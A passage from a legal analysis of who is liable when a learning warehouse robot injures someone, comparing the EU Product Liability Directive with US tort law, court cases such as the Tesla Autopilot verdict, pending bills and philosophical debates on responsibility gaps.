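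However, the defence will seldom succeed. Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the maker's own ignorance does not help it. The test also refers to the period of control. If researchers publish a way to detect a hazard when the robot is in its third year on the market, a maker that can still update the robot will struggle to rely on what people knew in the first. The maker has some room to argue that the "or" in the article lets it choose the earlier date, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control.

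How the technician describes the defect also matters. The maker has to show that the *defect* was undiscoverable, and a missing minimum distance is visible to anyone who reads the design, even though nobody could have predicted that this robot would settle at 0.4 metres in this warehouse. Anyone with a tape measure could have found the 0.4 metres in month five. Forgetting, which might weaken the person detector in variant B, is a well-known problem in machine learning. The defence is more likely to succeed where learning combines with something new to science, such as a failure that appears only when many learning robots interact and that no existing test could reveal.

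Some countries do not allow the defence at all. Under Article 18, a member state may keep existing rules that hold makers liable even for undiscoverable defects if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. It may also introduce new rules of this kind, but only for specific categories of products and only if the rules are proportionate and serve a public interest. Before doing so, it must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines used as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at the same firm, add that most of the national drafts keep the defence. No country in their survey has singled out robots or AI, though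 Article 18 would let one do so.

### When learning turns the robot into a new product

Article 4(18) refers first to product safety law to decide whether a change is a substantial modification, so the threshold for a warehouse robot will usually come from the rules on machinery. If safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the level of risk.

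Under recital 40, when a substantial modification is due to the continuous learning of an AI system, the product should count as made available or put into service at the time of the modification. Recital 40 mentions continuous learning by name, although Izquierdo Grau writes that recital 32 is the only one that sheds light on it.

The example robot plainly meets the fallback test's condition about risk, but the other condition is less certain. Passing people more closely and delivering faster is arguably a change in performance, but the maker may have foreseen it. If its risk assessment recorded that the planner might shorten passing distances, the change was not a substantial modification, however dangerous it became. But foreseeing the change would help the maker little unless it also prevented it, because the same document would show that the maker knew of the hazard and sold the robot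 without a limit, which is strong evidence that the design was defective from the start.

Gradual learning also makes it hard to date the new product. Recital 40 dates it from when the modification "is actually made", but the example robot changed by about 4 millimetres a day, so a court would have to choose a day on which the accumulated drift became substantial. If the robot were retrained periodically instead, the court could use the date the retrained version was released.

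This question matters mostly when the robot is old, because for a claim brought soon after the sale, Article 11(2) already prevents the maker from arguing that its software went wrong later.

### The ten-year limit

Under Article 17, the right to compensation ends ten years after the maker placed the product on the market or put it into service, unless the injured person has started proceedings by then. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A shorter limit of three years also runs from when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable.

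Suppose the maker sells a robot on 1 March 2027, and in June 2037 it injures someone because of a habit it learned the previous winter. The maker has updated the robot every month and still controls it. The right to claim under the Directive expired on 1 March 2037, three months before the accident. The injured person may still be able to sue for negligence under national law, but not under the new strict liability rules.

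A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period. If the habit learned in the winter of 2036 made the robot a new product, the right to compensation would last until the winter of 2046. Under recital 58, lesser updates do not restart the period. But under Article 17, the new period runs from when the modified product was "made available on the market or put into service" after the modification, and a robot that stays in the same aisle has not changed hands. Only recital 40 treats the modification itself as making the product available or putting it into service. To help the injured person, a court can read the article in light of the recital, but a maker will argue that a recital cannot restart the period when no new sale took place.

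Izquierdo Grau would avoid the problem by starting the ten-year period when the product leaves the maker's control. He points out that Article 7(2)(e) already uses this moment to assess defects, and that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. It is odd that a maker can still have control over a robot, and duties related to it, but no liability under the Directive after the tenth year. If the maker supported the robot in the example until 2040, his rule would allow claims until 2050.

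Izquierdo Grau's rule has much to recommend it as a reform, but it is difficult to accept as a reading of the present law. Article 17 states the starting date plainly, and lawmakers did not use the idea of control there, although they used it in Articles 7 and 11. Izquierdo Grau records that the European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, suggested that the limit should protect a maker against claims for damage caused by machine learning only if the maker could prove that the defect was there at the outset. Lawmakers did not adopt this suggestion. His rule might also encourage makers to end support early, since each further year of updates would extend their liability by a year. He accepts that ten years may be long enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly, which is plausible for phones but less so for industrial machinery.

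### Robots sold before 9 December 2026

Most robots that will be learning in 2027 are already at work, and Article 21 of the new Directive keeps the 1985 Directive in force for them. The new Directive's original text covered only products sold *after* 9 December 2026, so a robot sold on that day fell under neither Directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

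Which rules apply can decide a case, because a maker sued under the 1985 rules can still argue that the defect arose after sale, even if it came from software the maker controls. The owner of an older robot, or someone it injures, may therefore want to show that what the robot learned after the new law began to apply made it a new product under that law.

Under recital 39, a substantially modified product that is then made available or put into service counts as a new product. Recital 40 treats that product as reaching the market when the modification took place. If an older robot's learning amounts to a substantial modification in August 2027, then arguably the new product reached the market that month and the new Directive covers it.

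The argument that a substantial modification brings an older robot under the Directive faces two difficulties. First, the Directive applies to products "placed on the market or put into service", and it defines placing on the market as the *first* time that anyone makes a product available in the Union. The argument therefore works only if the modified robot is a different product, with a first time of its own. Second, Recital 63 gives legal certainty as the reason for excluding older products, and that certainty would suffer if a robot moved from one regime to the other at some unidentifiable point in a gradual drift. The argument is reasonably strong when a maker replaces an older robot's whole driving model in a single update that meets the test for a substantial modification. It is speculative for a robot that has drifted by a few millimetres a day. Ordinary learning that falls short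 of a substantial modification leaves an older robot under the old law.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive binds the member states, so injured people normally rely on the national law that implements it. All 27 states must have that law in force by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline.

Fewer than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had adopted their laws: Hungary on 16 December 2025, Lithuania on 25 June 2026 and Croatia on 7 July 2026. Twelve more had drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps, and the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

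Germany's Bundestag has since passed the government's bill. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that it passed in the week of 8 October, the date scheduled for the vote (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The German law covers software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's draft was open for consultation until 12 November, and as of 7 November the government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

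A person injured in a state that is late to implement the Directive generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. If the state has no new law in force when a robot sold there in January 2027 breaks somebody's wrist, the court will have to start from the existing national rules and interpret them in line with the Directive as far as their wording allows. Those rules still contain the defence that the defect arose after sale, and a court may not be able to read an exception for learning software into them. The injured person might then have to sue the state for its delay or argue that the robot was defective from the beginning.

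## How would courts in the United States treat harm from learned behaviour?

The United States has no single product liability statute. State courts and legislatures make most of the law, so the technician's claim might succeed in one state and fail in another. Lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A rule in the Restatement has no legal force in a state until that state's courts adopt it, and some states have rejected parts of the Restatement.

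### Three kinds of defect

Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

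A manufacturing defect claim would suit the technician best, because it does not depend on how careful the maker was. The maker's specification presumably set a passing distance of 1 metre, and this robot had departed from it. With on-device learning, it may even have differed from every other robot of its model, much as a car with one badly cast wheel differs from the rest. But the maker can reply that the learning was part of the intended design and worked as its engineers meant it to. It can also argue that the robot met the specification on the day of sale, which is the relevant date for a manufacturing defect.

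All three definitions refer to the time of sale or distribution, and some states have similar rules in their statutes. Florida courts must judge a design by what was known when the maker built the product, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed in support of Tesla. The rule protects makers from hindsight, since a car built in 2019 has to meet only the standards of 2019. Under this rule, a court would have to examine a learning robot as it was when sold, when it kept 1 metre away from people and hurt nobody. The European Directive sets a later date if the maker keeps control after the sale, but the Restatement has no such rule.

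The technician therefore does better to challenge the robot's design. In Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, John Villasenor describes software that has read thousands of MRI scans and become better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at spotting others. He suggests that a patient could allege a design defect, because the engineers could and should have built software that would not get worse at some abnormalities as it improved at others. The technician can likewise argue that the design should have limited the robot's learning, as in the European claim. This also settles Stewart's doubt about which "design" to challenge, because the maker chose the learning rule before the sale.

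The technician could also claim that the maker failed to warn, since the manual could have included an instruction to measure the passing distance every month. Makers need not warn of obvious dangers, but a drift of 4 millimetres a day is hardly obvious. Causation would be difficult to prove. The warning would have gone to the warehouse, so the technician would have to show that somebody there would have read and followed it.

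### What people expect, and what a safer design would cost

American courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The risk-utility test requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Florida uses both tests. The Restatement treats consumer expectations as only one factor in the risk-utility test, and California reserves the consumer-expectations test for products that people can judge from everyday experience.

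Most people would expect a delivery robot not to hit them, but few know how much room it should leave. In California, the maker would therefore argue that the jury needs experts and that the risk-utility test should apply. Elsewhere, it might argue that the ordinary consumer of a warehouse robot is a warehouse operator, and that this operator had bought a robot advertised as getting faster with practice. The European test refers to the public at large, so that argument would be weaker there.

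The consumer expectations test concerns how safely a product performs, and people can expect a robot to keep its distance without knowing which software makes it do so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce instead focuses on specific features, arguing that Tesla's car was not defective for lacking certain safety features because no ordinary consumer in 2019 expected them. By that reasoning, a robot with no limit on its learning would not be defective either, since hardly anybody expects such a limit.

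The risk-utility test suits the technician better, because the alternative design is simple: a minimum passing distance of 1 metre that learning cannot change. Suppose, as in the invented figures used earlier, that the robot injures someone once in 400,000 trips at 0.4 metres, and would do so once in 2 million trips with the limit. Suppose also that an average injury costs $50,000 in treatment, lost pay and pain. The limit then prevents harm worth 10 cents per trip:

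(1/400,000 − 1/2,000,000) × $50,000 = $0.10

The limit also has a cost. If the robot passes two people per trip and the limit adds 1.5 seconds each time, the robot loses 3 seconds per trip, which costs 1.7 cents at $20 per hour of robot time. Writing and testing the limit might cost $100,000. Spread over 1,000 robots that each make 100 trips a day for 250 days, this adds 0.4 cents per trip in the first year. In total, the limit costs 2.1 cents per trip and saves 10 cents, so leaving it out looks unreasonable.

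The maker's best reply is that an hour of delay might cost far more than $20 if late crates hold up a packing line. If it costs more than roughly $115, the limit would cost more than it saves. The technician could then propose something cheaper, such as having the robot slow down near people, since the technician needs to show only one reasonable alternative.

A court would also consider whether the alternative design creates new dangers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the example of automatic braking for obstacles outside a car's lane, which might brake for a hazard that isn't there and cause a rear-end collision. In a warehouse, a robot that must stay 1 metre from people may be unable to pass anyone in a narrow aisle and could block an exit. The maker could raise that objection, though it is mainly a reason to let the robot wait where it won't block the way.

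In variant B, where the stopping function learns, the alternative design is to lock that function and let only the route planner learn. The drawback is that the robot would make some unnecessary stops. Most robots at work today already run on frozen models, so the maker would have trouble arguing that this design is impractical.

The American test counts only foreseeable risks, and in most states the injured person has to prove that the risk was foreseeable. The technician can probably prove this, because engineers who reward speed but not clearance can foresee that the robot will learn to leave less room, even if they cannot predict the exact distance of 0.4 metres. A learned habit that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen would not count. In Europe, the maker would instead have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

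Villasenor would hold companies responsible even for changes they could not foresee, because they advertise a product's ability to learn and charge for it. He would also extend the risk-utility test to the choices that software makes as it updates itself. A court could then weigh each shortened pass, for example, against the longer one it replaced. The technician's claim would no longer depend on what the robot was like on the day of sale. But this is a proposal for how the law should adapt, and a court could not easily reconcile it with a statute like Florida's.

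### Duties after the sale

The Restatement also gives sellers some duties that arise later. A seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would. That depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
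- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The power to update a robot remotely makes a duty to warn easier to establish. The robot's maker knows every customer and can send a message to every machine, whereas a kettle company may not know who owns its kettles.

Whether the maker should have known about the drift depends partly on whether it had a duty to watch for it. Courts have traditionally expected drug companies to keep studying their products after sale, but they have been reluctant to ask this of manufacturers in general because constant monitoring is expensive. Expense is a weak argument for a maker whose robots already report their passing distances. A maker that collects no data can argue it more convincingly, so the rule may favour makers that collect none. The design claim partly offsets this, since a robot is arguably defective in design if nobody can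 see what it has learned.

The duty to recall is much narrower. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Federal agencies can order recalls of cars and consumer goods, but none has a general power to recall warehouse robots. So a maker that discovers the drift may have to warn the warehouse without having to fix the robot.

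This restraint makes sense when a recall means tracing and repairing thousands of machines, but much less when the repair is an overnight download. Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Proximity Driven Liability* (2014) that companies' obligations may grow as they gain more information about, and control over, the products they have sold. His argument is persuasive for a robot that its maker already updates every month. A court that follows the Restatement closely could still require only a warning.

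### Is an update a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold commercially. Other things can qualify if they are distributed and used in a similar way, but services cannot. A robot with software installed is clearly a product. It is less certain whether a later update, or a model that runs on a supplier's server, is one too. If either is a service, the technician generally has to prove that its provider was negligent.

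The classification also affects the date as of which a court judges a defect. If an update is a product, it has its own time of distribution, and a court can judge the version that hurt the technician as it was when the maker released it. That would largely solve the time-of-sale problem for retraining and fleet learning, but not for on-device learning, because nobody distributed the version that the robot produced in the warehouse.

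Courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a scoring system for pre-trial release in New Jersey was not a product under that state's law. In a 2023 case against social media companies, a federal judge in California declined to decide whether a platform as a whole was a product and instead compared each disputed feature with tangible products. More recently, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim against the developer of a chatbot to proceed. That ruling came before any trial, so it did not establish that the chatbot was defective.

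Courts seem more willing to treat software as a product when the complaint concerns how it works than when it concerns the information or ideas it conveys. An update to a route planner is therefore likely to count as a product, since it steers a heavy machine and conveys no ideas.

### The nearest real cases

The most important American verdict so far concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

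Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in June 2025 the judge allowed the design claims to go to trial. He ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work, and because it did too little to keep them attentive. McGee's car had shut Autopilot off 23 times in three months because he was not paying attention, but each time he could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive.

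In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

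The verdict is encouraging for the technician. The jury held a maker partly responsible for leaving out limits on its system, even though a human had made an obvious mistake, so the robot's maker may still be liable despite the crookedly loaded crate. But the claim concerned features that were missing when Tesla built the car, and the jury did not have to decide anything about learning after sale. A jury's verdict also sets no precedent for other courts, though a decision on appeal could.

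Other cases have settled before courts could rule on them. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a California crash that killed the driver of a Model S. The car had hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that Tesla has settled several other cases since the Florida verdict.

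The case closest to the example robot's workplace concerns the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts factory in Ionia, Michigan. In July 2015 a robot arm entered the section of the production line where she was working and crushed her head. In 2017 her husband sued several companies involved in the robots and the line, alleging that safeguards had failed and that the arm should never have been able to enter that section. The claim did not depend on the robot having learned anything. Writers on robot law cite the case mostly for its facts.

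*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) begins with what was probably the first American lawsuit to accuse a robot of driving negligently. In December 2017, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began to change lanes in San Francisco at 12 miles per hour, then returned to its original lane. It clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap, and he fell and injured his shoulder. The police blamed Nilsson in their report, but he sued General Motors in January 2018, alleging that the car itself had driven carelessly. The parties settled later that year, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

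None of these cases decided who pays for harm caused by behaviour that a product learned after sale. An American court may have ruled on that question, but no such ruling has become a landmark. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that precedents are scarce even for AI agents that exist only as software.

### Is ordinary negligence enough?

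Casey thinks courts already have the legal tools to handle these cases. An injured person can prove fault with circumstantial evidence, without finding a faulty line of code. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily would not happen without it. Casey expects this inference to be easier to draw about robots than about many human drivers, because robots record their movements in detail. He also doubts that strict product liability avoids questions of blame, since a claim over a product's design already requires proving fault.

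Product liability law allows a similar inference. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017, leaving the state's presumption of a defect intact. An owner's changes to a product therefore do not always defeat the claim.

Many of the scholars whom Casey opposes want new rules. David Vladeck, in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), favours strict liability for accidents that nobody can trace to human error. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019) would make manufacturers pay for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, whether or not the vehicle was defective. By contrast, Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), would judge a system's conduct by the standard of negligence once its maker shows that the system is safer than a person.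 He wants this rule to encourage the replacement of dangerous human work with safer machines.

Casey's approach works well for the example robot. The records show hundreds of close passes before the accident, and a jury could readily infer that a careful maker would have prevented them. The approach works less well for a habit that no careful maker would have foreseen, because there is no negligence to infer. Under a negligence rule, the technician would bear that loss. Under the rule that Abraham and Rabin propose for cars, the maker would bear it and could spread the cost across the price of its robots. Choosing between these rules means judging who should bear bad luck, and better records would not help with that judgement. Such cases may be rare today, since the hazards of rewarding speed are well known, but they could become more common as robots learn in ways that their makers understand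 less well.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Eastland reports that the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law rather than new rules. Congress has not passed a product liability statute for AI. The proposal closest to traditional product liability is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court.

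The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the product. That would help the technician, but the definition refers to the processes used to *produce* the system, and the maker could argue that production ended before the robot reached the warehouse. A defect must also exist "at the time of sale or distribution", which remains a difficulty when the robot learns the behaviour after sale. A customer's modification would count against the customer only if it was a deliberate change that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Gradual drift caused by the maker's own learning rule is not a deliberate change by the warehouse.

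The requirement to prove a reasonable alternative design appears in the bill's section on careless design, but it does not clearly apply to the separate strict liability claim, which holds a developer liable even if it took "all possible care". Bexis (2025), a lawyer who writes from the defence side, points out that the bill has no standalone claim for a manufacturing defect. That omission would matter little to the technician, because his manufacturing claim is weak. As of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page showed that the bill had not advanced past introduction.

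The other federal proposals are mostly about software agents or the largest AI models:

- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- Senate negotiators were working on another duty of care in September, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
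- A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.

The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

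State legislatures have moved in different directions. In Florida, a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee on 13 March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again, according to Electrek. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The robot's maker could not defend itself in California by arguing that the robot had taught itself to pass at 0.4 metres. The maker could still dispute that the learning caused the injury, or that anyone could have foreseen it.

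## Who answers when a customer or other robots taught the behaviour, and can it be nobody?

California's rule bars the defence that no human may be responsible when a machine has taught itself something harmful. Philosophers have debated this argument for two decades, and it goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the idea that people can justly answer only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

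Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the user. The manual describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible if the machine does anything else. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

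A machine that learns on the job does not fit this arrangement. A manual cannot list behaviour the machine has yet to learn. The maker cannot read what a neural network has learned from its parameters, and tests soon go out of date because the parameters keep changing. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks part of the maker's control passes to the machine's surroundings, where many people influence the machine but none directs it. The user cannot predict the machine either. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such useful machines, so it has to find some way to deal with harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

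One of his cases involves a robot very similar to the example robot. An advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that a maker who cannot predict a particular collision has no control over the risk of one. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. That point is most of the case for holding a robot maker responsible. The maker of the example robot could not have known that a technician would be standing by the lift in month five, but it knew that it was rewarding speed and had set no minimum distance.

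### Control over the decision to use a robot

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann compare the users of such machines to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew of the risk and chose to drive.

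They regard the user of an autonomous system as the most obvious person to blame, since users ought to know what kinds of accident can happen. That seems right for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. A warehouse manager knows that a robot can hit people, but may not know that it is learning to pass them more closely. The maker knows or should know this, so in the example their reasoning applies better to the maker than to the user.

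*The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the bolder claim that the commander has enough control to deserve blame simply because he could have left the weapon switched off. This goes too far, because anyone who switches on a kettle could have left it off, and nobody blames them if the wiring was faulty. Lauwaert and Oimann avoid the problem by requiring that the person knew or should have known of the risk, but they then have to accept a possible responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

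Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that such gaps are a significant problem. He imagines an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but she is clearly to blame for her carelessness, so a gap can arise only when everyone took due care. He challenges those who believe in the gap to describe a case where the machine's autonomy creates it. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, add that humans have similar trouble understanding and controlling their own behaviour, so the problem is not unique to machines, though machines can make it worse.

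Suppose the maker fixes the passing distance at 1 metre, tests the robot thoroughly and reviews its records every week. The robot still learns that people move aside faster when it brakes sharply behind them, and one day this startles a worker, who falls off a ladder. Perhaps nobody was careless. But perhaps nobody would be to blame either if an ordinary trolley with squealing brakes had caused the same fall. Learning may make blameless accidents more common, which is a practical worry, but it probably does not create a new moral problem.

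### Paying without being to blame

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and his conclusion would be much less convincing if he separated them. Königs separates blame from the duty to compensate, and doubts that it is always unjust to make a blameless person pay for harm they caused. Strict liability relies on this separation, so the worker who fell off the ladder could claim compensation from the maker by showing that the robot was defective, even if everyone at the company had done nothing wrong.

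This deals with much of the legal worry, but an injured person may also want to know who did wrong, and they won't learn that from a payment that doesn't depend on fault. It also doesn't help them if the robot was not defective, and on its own it does not settle who pays when several companies contributed to what the robot learned.

### When many people contributed

Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a responsibility gap from the older "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to work out how much each contributed. For example, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people, one crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable anyway. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* identifies the same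 problem in AI, where engineers, data curators, executives and users all have a part and institutions often fail to record who answers for what.

When several parties could be responsible, an injured person may be no better off than if there were none. According to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, the law can hold the wrong person responsible, often the human nearest the machine, or let several companies each avoid liability by blaming the others. Even if a court accepts that responsibility is shared, it still has to decide each party's share, and the injured person may have to wait while it does.

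### How the Directive divides the bill

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the injured person can largely avoid that wait. Article 8 makes the maker of a defective product liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component caused the product's defect and the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. If the product's maker is outside the EU, the technician can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name either a liable company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the technician's request.

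Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the technician can collect the full amount from any one of them. Under Article 13, a maker's liability is not reduced because someone else's act contributed to the harm, but it can be reduced if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was also at fault.

Article 14 lets a company that has paid compensation seek a contribution from others that are liable under Article 8. A warehouse that only uses a robot is not liable under Article 8, so the maker has to rely on national law or their contract to recover anything from it.

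Suppose the technician's claim is worth €60,000, and a court would hold the maker 70% responsible and a careless warehouse 30%. The maker owes the technician the whole €60,000, and may recover €18,000 from the warehouse if national law allows. If the warehouse has gone bankrupt, the maker bears that €18,000 and the technician still receives the full €60,000. If the court reduced the claim by 20% because the technician had stepped over a barrier, the maker would owe €48,000.

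### The warehouse set the speed target

In one version of the accident, the maker's software lets each customer set a target for deliveries per hour. The warehouse sets one that the robot can meet only by passing close to people, and the robot learns to do so.

The maker remains liable, because it could foresee that customers would use a setting it supplied, and a robot that gives up its safe distance to meet a target is probably defective. Article 13 prevents the maker from reducing the technician's claim by blaming the warehouse. The maker would be in a much better position if it had locked the minimum distance and the warehouse had bypassed the lock. It could then argue that the robot was not defective, and Article 13 protects the technician only if the robot was defective.

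The technician can also sue the warehouse for negligence under national law. Choosing a high target from a menu is hardly careless in itself, but it becomes careless if the manual warned that high targets reduce clearance, or if staff had complained about close passes and the manager left the target unchanged.

### A worker taught it a bad habit

In another version, which fits variant B, an impatient packer has waved the robot on and so taught it to stop less readily. The result under product liability law is much the same as for the speed target. A robot that any hurried employee can train to stop less readily is less safe than the public expects, and the packer's part in the training does not reduce the maker's liability.

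The maker may be liable even when someone deliberately sabotages the robot. The lawmakers give the example of a third party who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The maker remains fully liable if that weakness made the product defective. But if a saboteur spent weeks staging false encounters with dummies, the maker could plausibly argue that no reasonable design could have withstood the sabotage.

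In most legal systems, employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the technician would normally sue the warehouse rather than the packer, who probably could not pay. The packer was negligent only if they had reason to know that they were teaching the robot. If nobody told the staff that the robot learned from their gestures, the fault lies with the warehouse for not training them, or with the maker if its manual never mentioned it.

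The position changes if the robot injures one of the warehouse's own employees. Workers' compensation, or a public accident insurance scheme, usually pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages without proof of fault. In exchange, employees in most American states generally cannot sue their employer for negligence, and Germany has a similar rule. They can still sue the robot's maker, which helps explain why lawsuits like the one over Wanda Holbrook's death name the companies behind the robots. A packer hurt by the habit they had taught the robot might receive less from the maker, because teaching it may count as their own fault.

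The cost may still end up with the maker. Under Article 5 of the Directive, an insurer that has taken over the injured person's rights can bring the claim. The technician, who works for a lift company, would probably be covered by that company's scheme. The technician could usually sue the warehouse as well, because it is not their employer.

### Another customer's robots taught it

Now suppose the habit came from another customer's warehouse, where passing people at 0.4 metres has never hurt anyone. The maker trained a new model on that site's records and sent it to the whole fleet.

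Liability is easiest to allocate in this version. The maker is liable because it chose to use those records and released the result. The other customer did nothing wrong on its own premises and owed no obvious duty to a technician it had never heard of. It probably doesn't count as the maker of a component either. The Directive allows components to be intangible, but its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and driving records are information. If the other customer had sent false records on purpose, the maker could try to recover its loss under their contract, but it would have to pay the technician first.

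Many robot makers will buy the model from a specialist, which is jointly liable if the model is defective. The specialist has a defence if the defect comes from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions, such as an instruction to reward only delivery time. If the specialist is a small company, the robot maker can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from it, but the technician can still claim from both.

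### An integrator retrained it without permission

Integrators are companies that adapt robots and install them at a customer's site. An integrator might retrain the route planner so the maker's robot drives faster, then supply the robot to the warehouse, all without asking the maker.

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The integrator is therefore strictly liable to the technician, as if it had built the robot. The integrator can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the robot that its changes did not affect. If the crate had fallen because of a badly welded shelf, for example, the maker would be liable instead of the integrator.

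For connected robots, "outside the manufacturer's control" is most sensibly read to mean that the manufacturer neither made nor authorised the modification. The preamble's narrow view of consent supports this reading. Because the power to send updates counts as control, a literal reading would mean that no integrator could ever become the manufacturer of a connected robot, and the original maker would be responsible for retraining it had never heard of.

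On that reading, the maker can argue that the defect arose later, from software it did not control. That argument succeeds only if the original robot was not defective. If the maker's own planner could also have drifted to 0.4 metres, the robot already lacked the necessary limit before the integrator worked on it, and both companies may be liable for the full amount.

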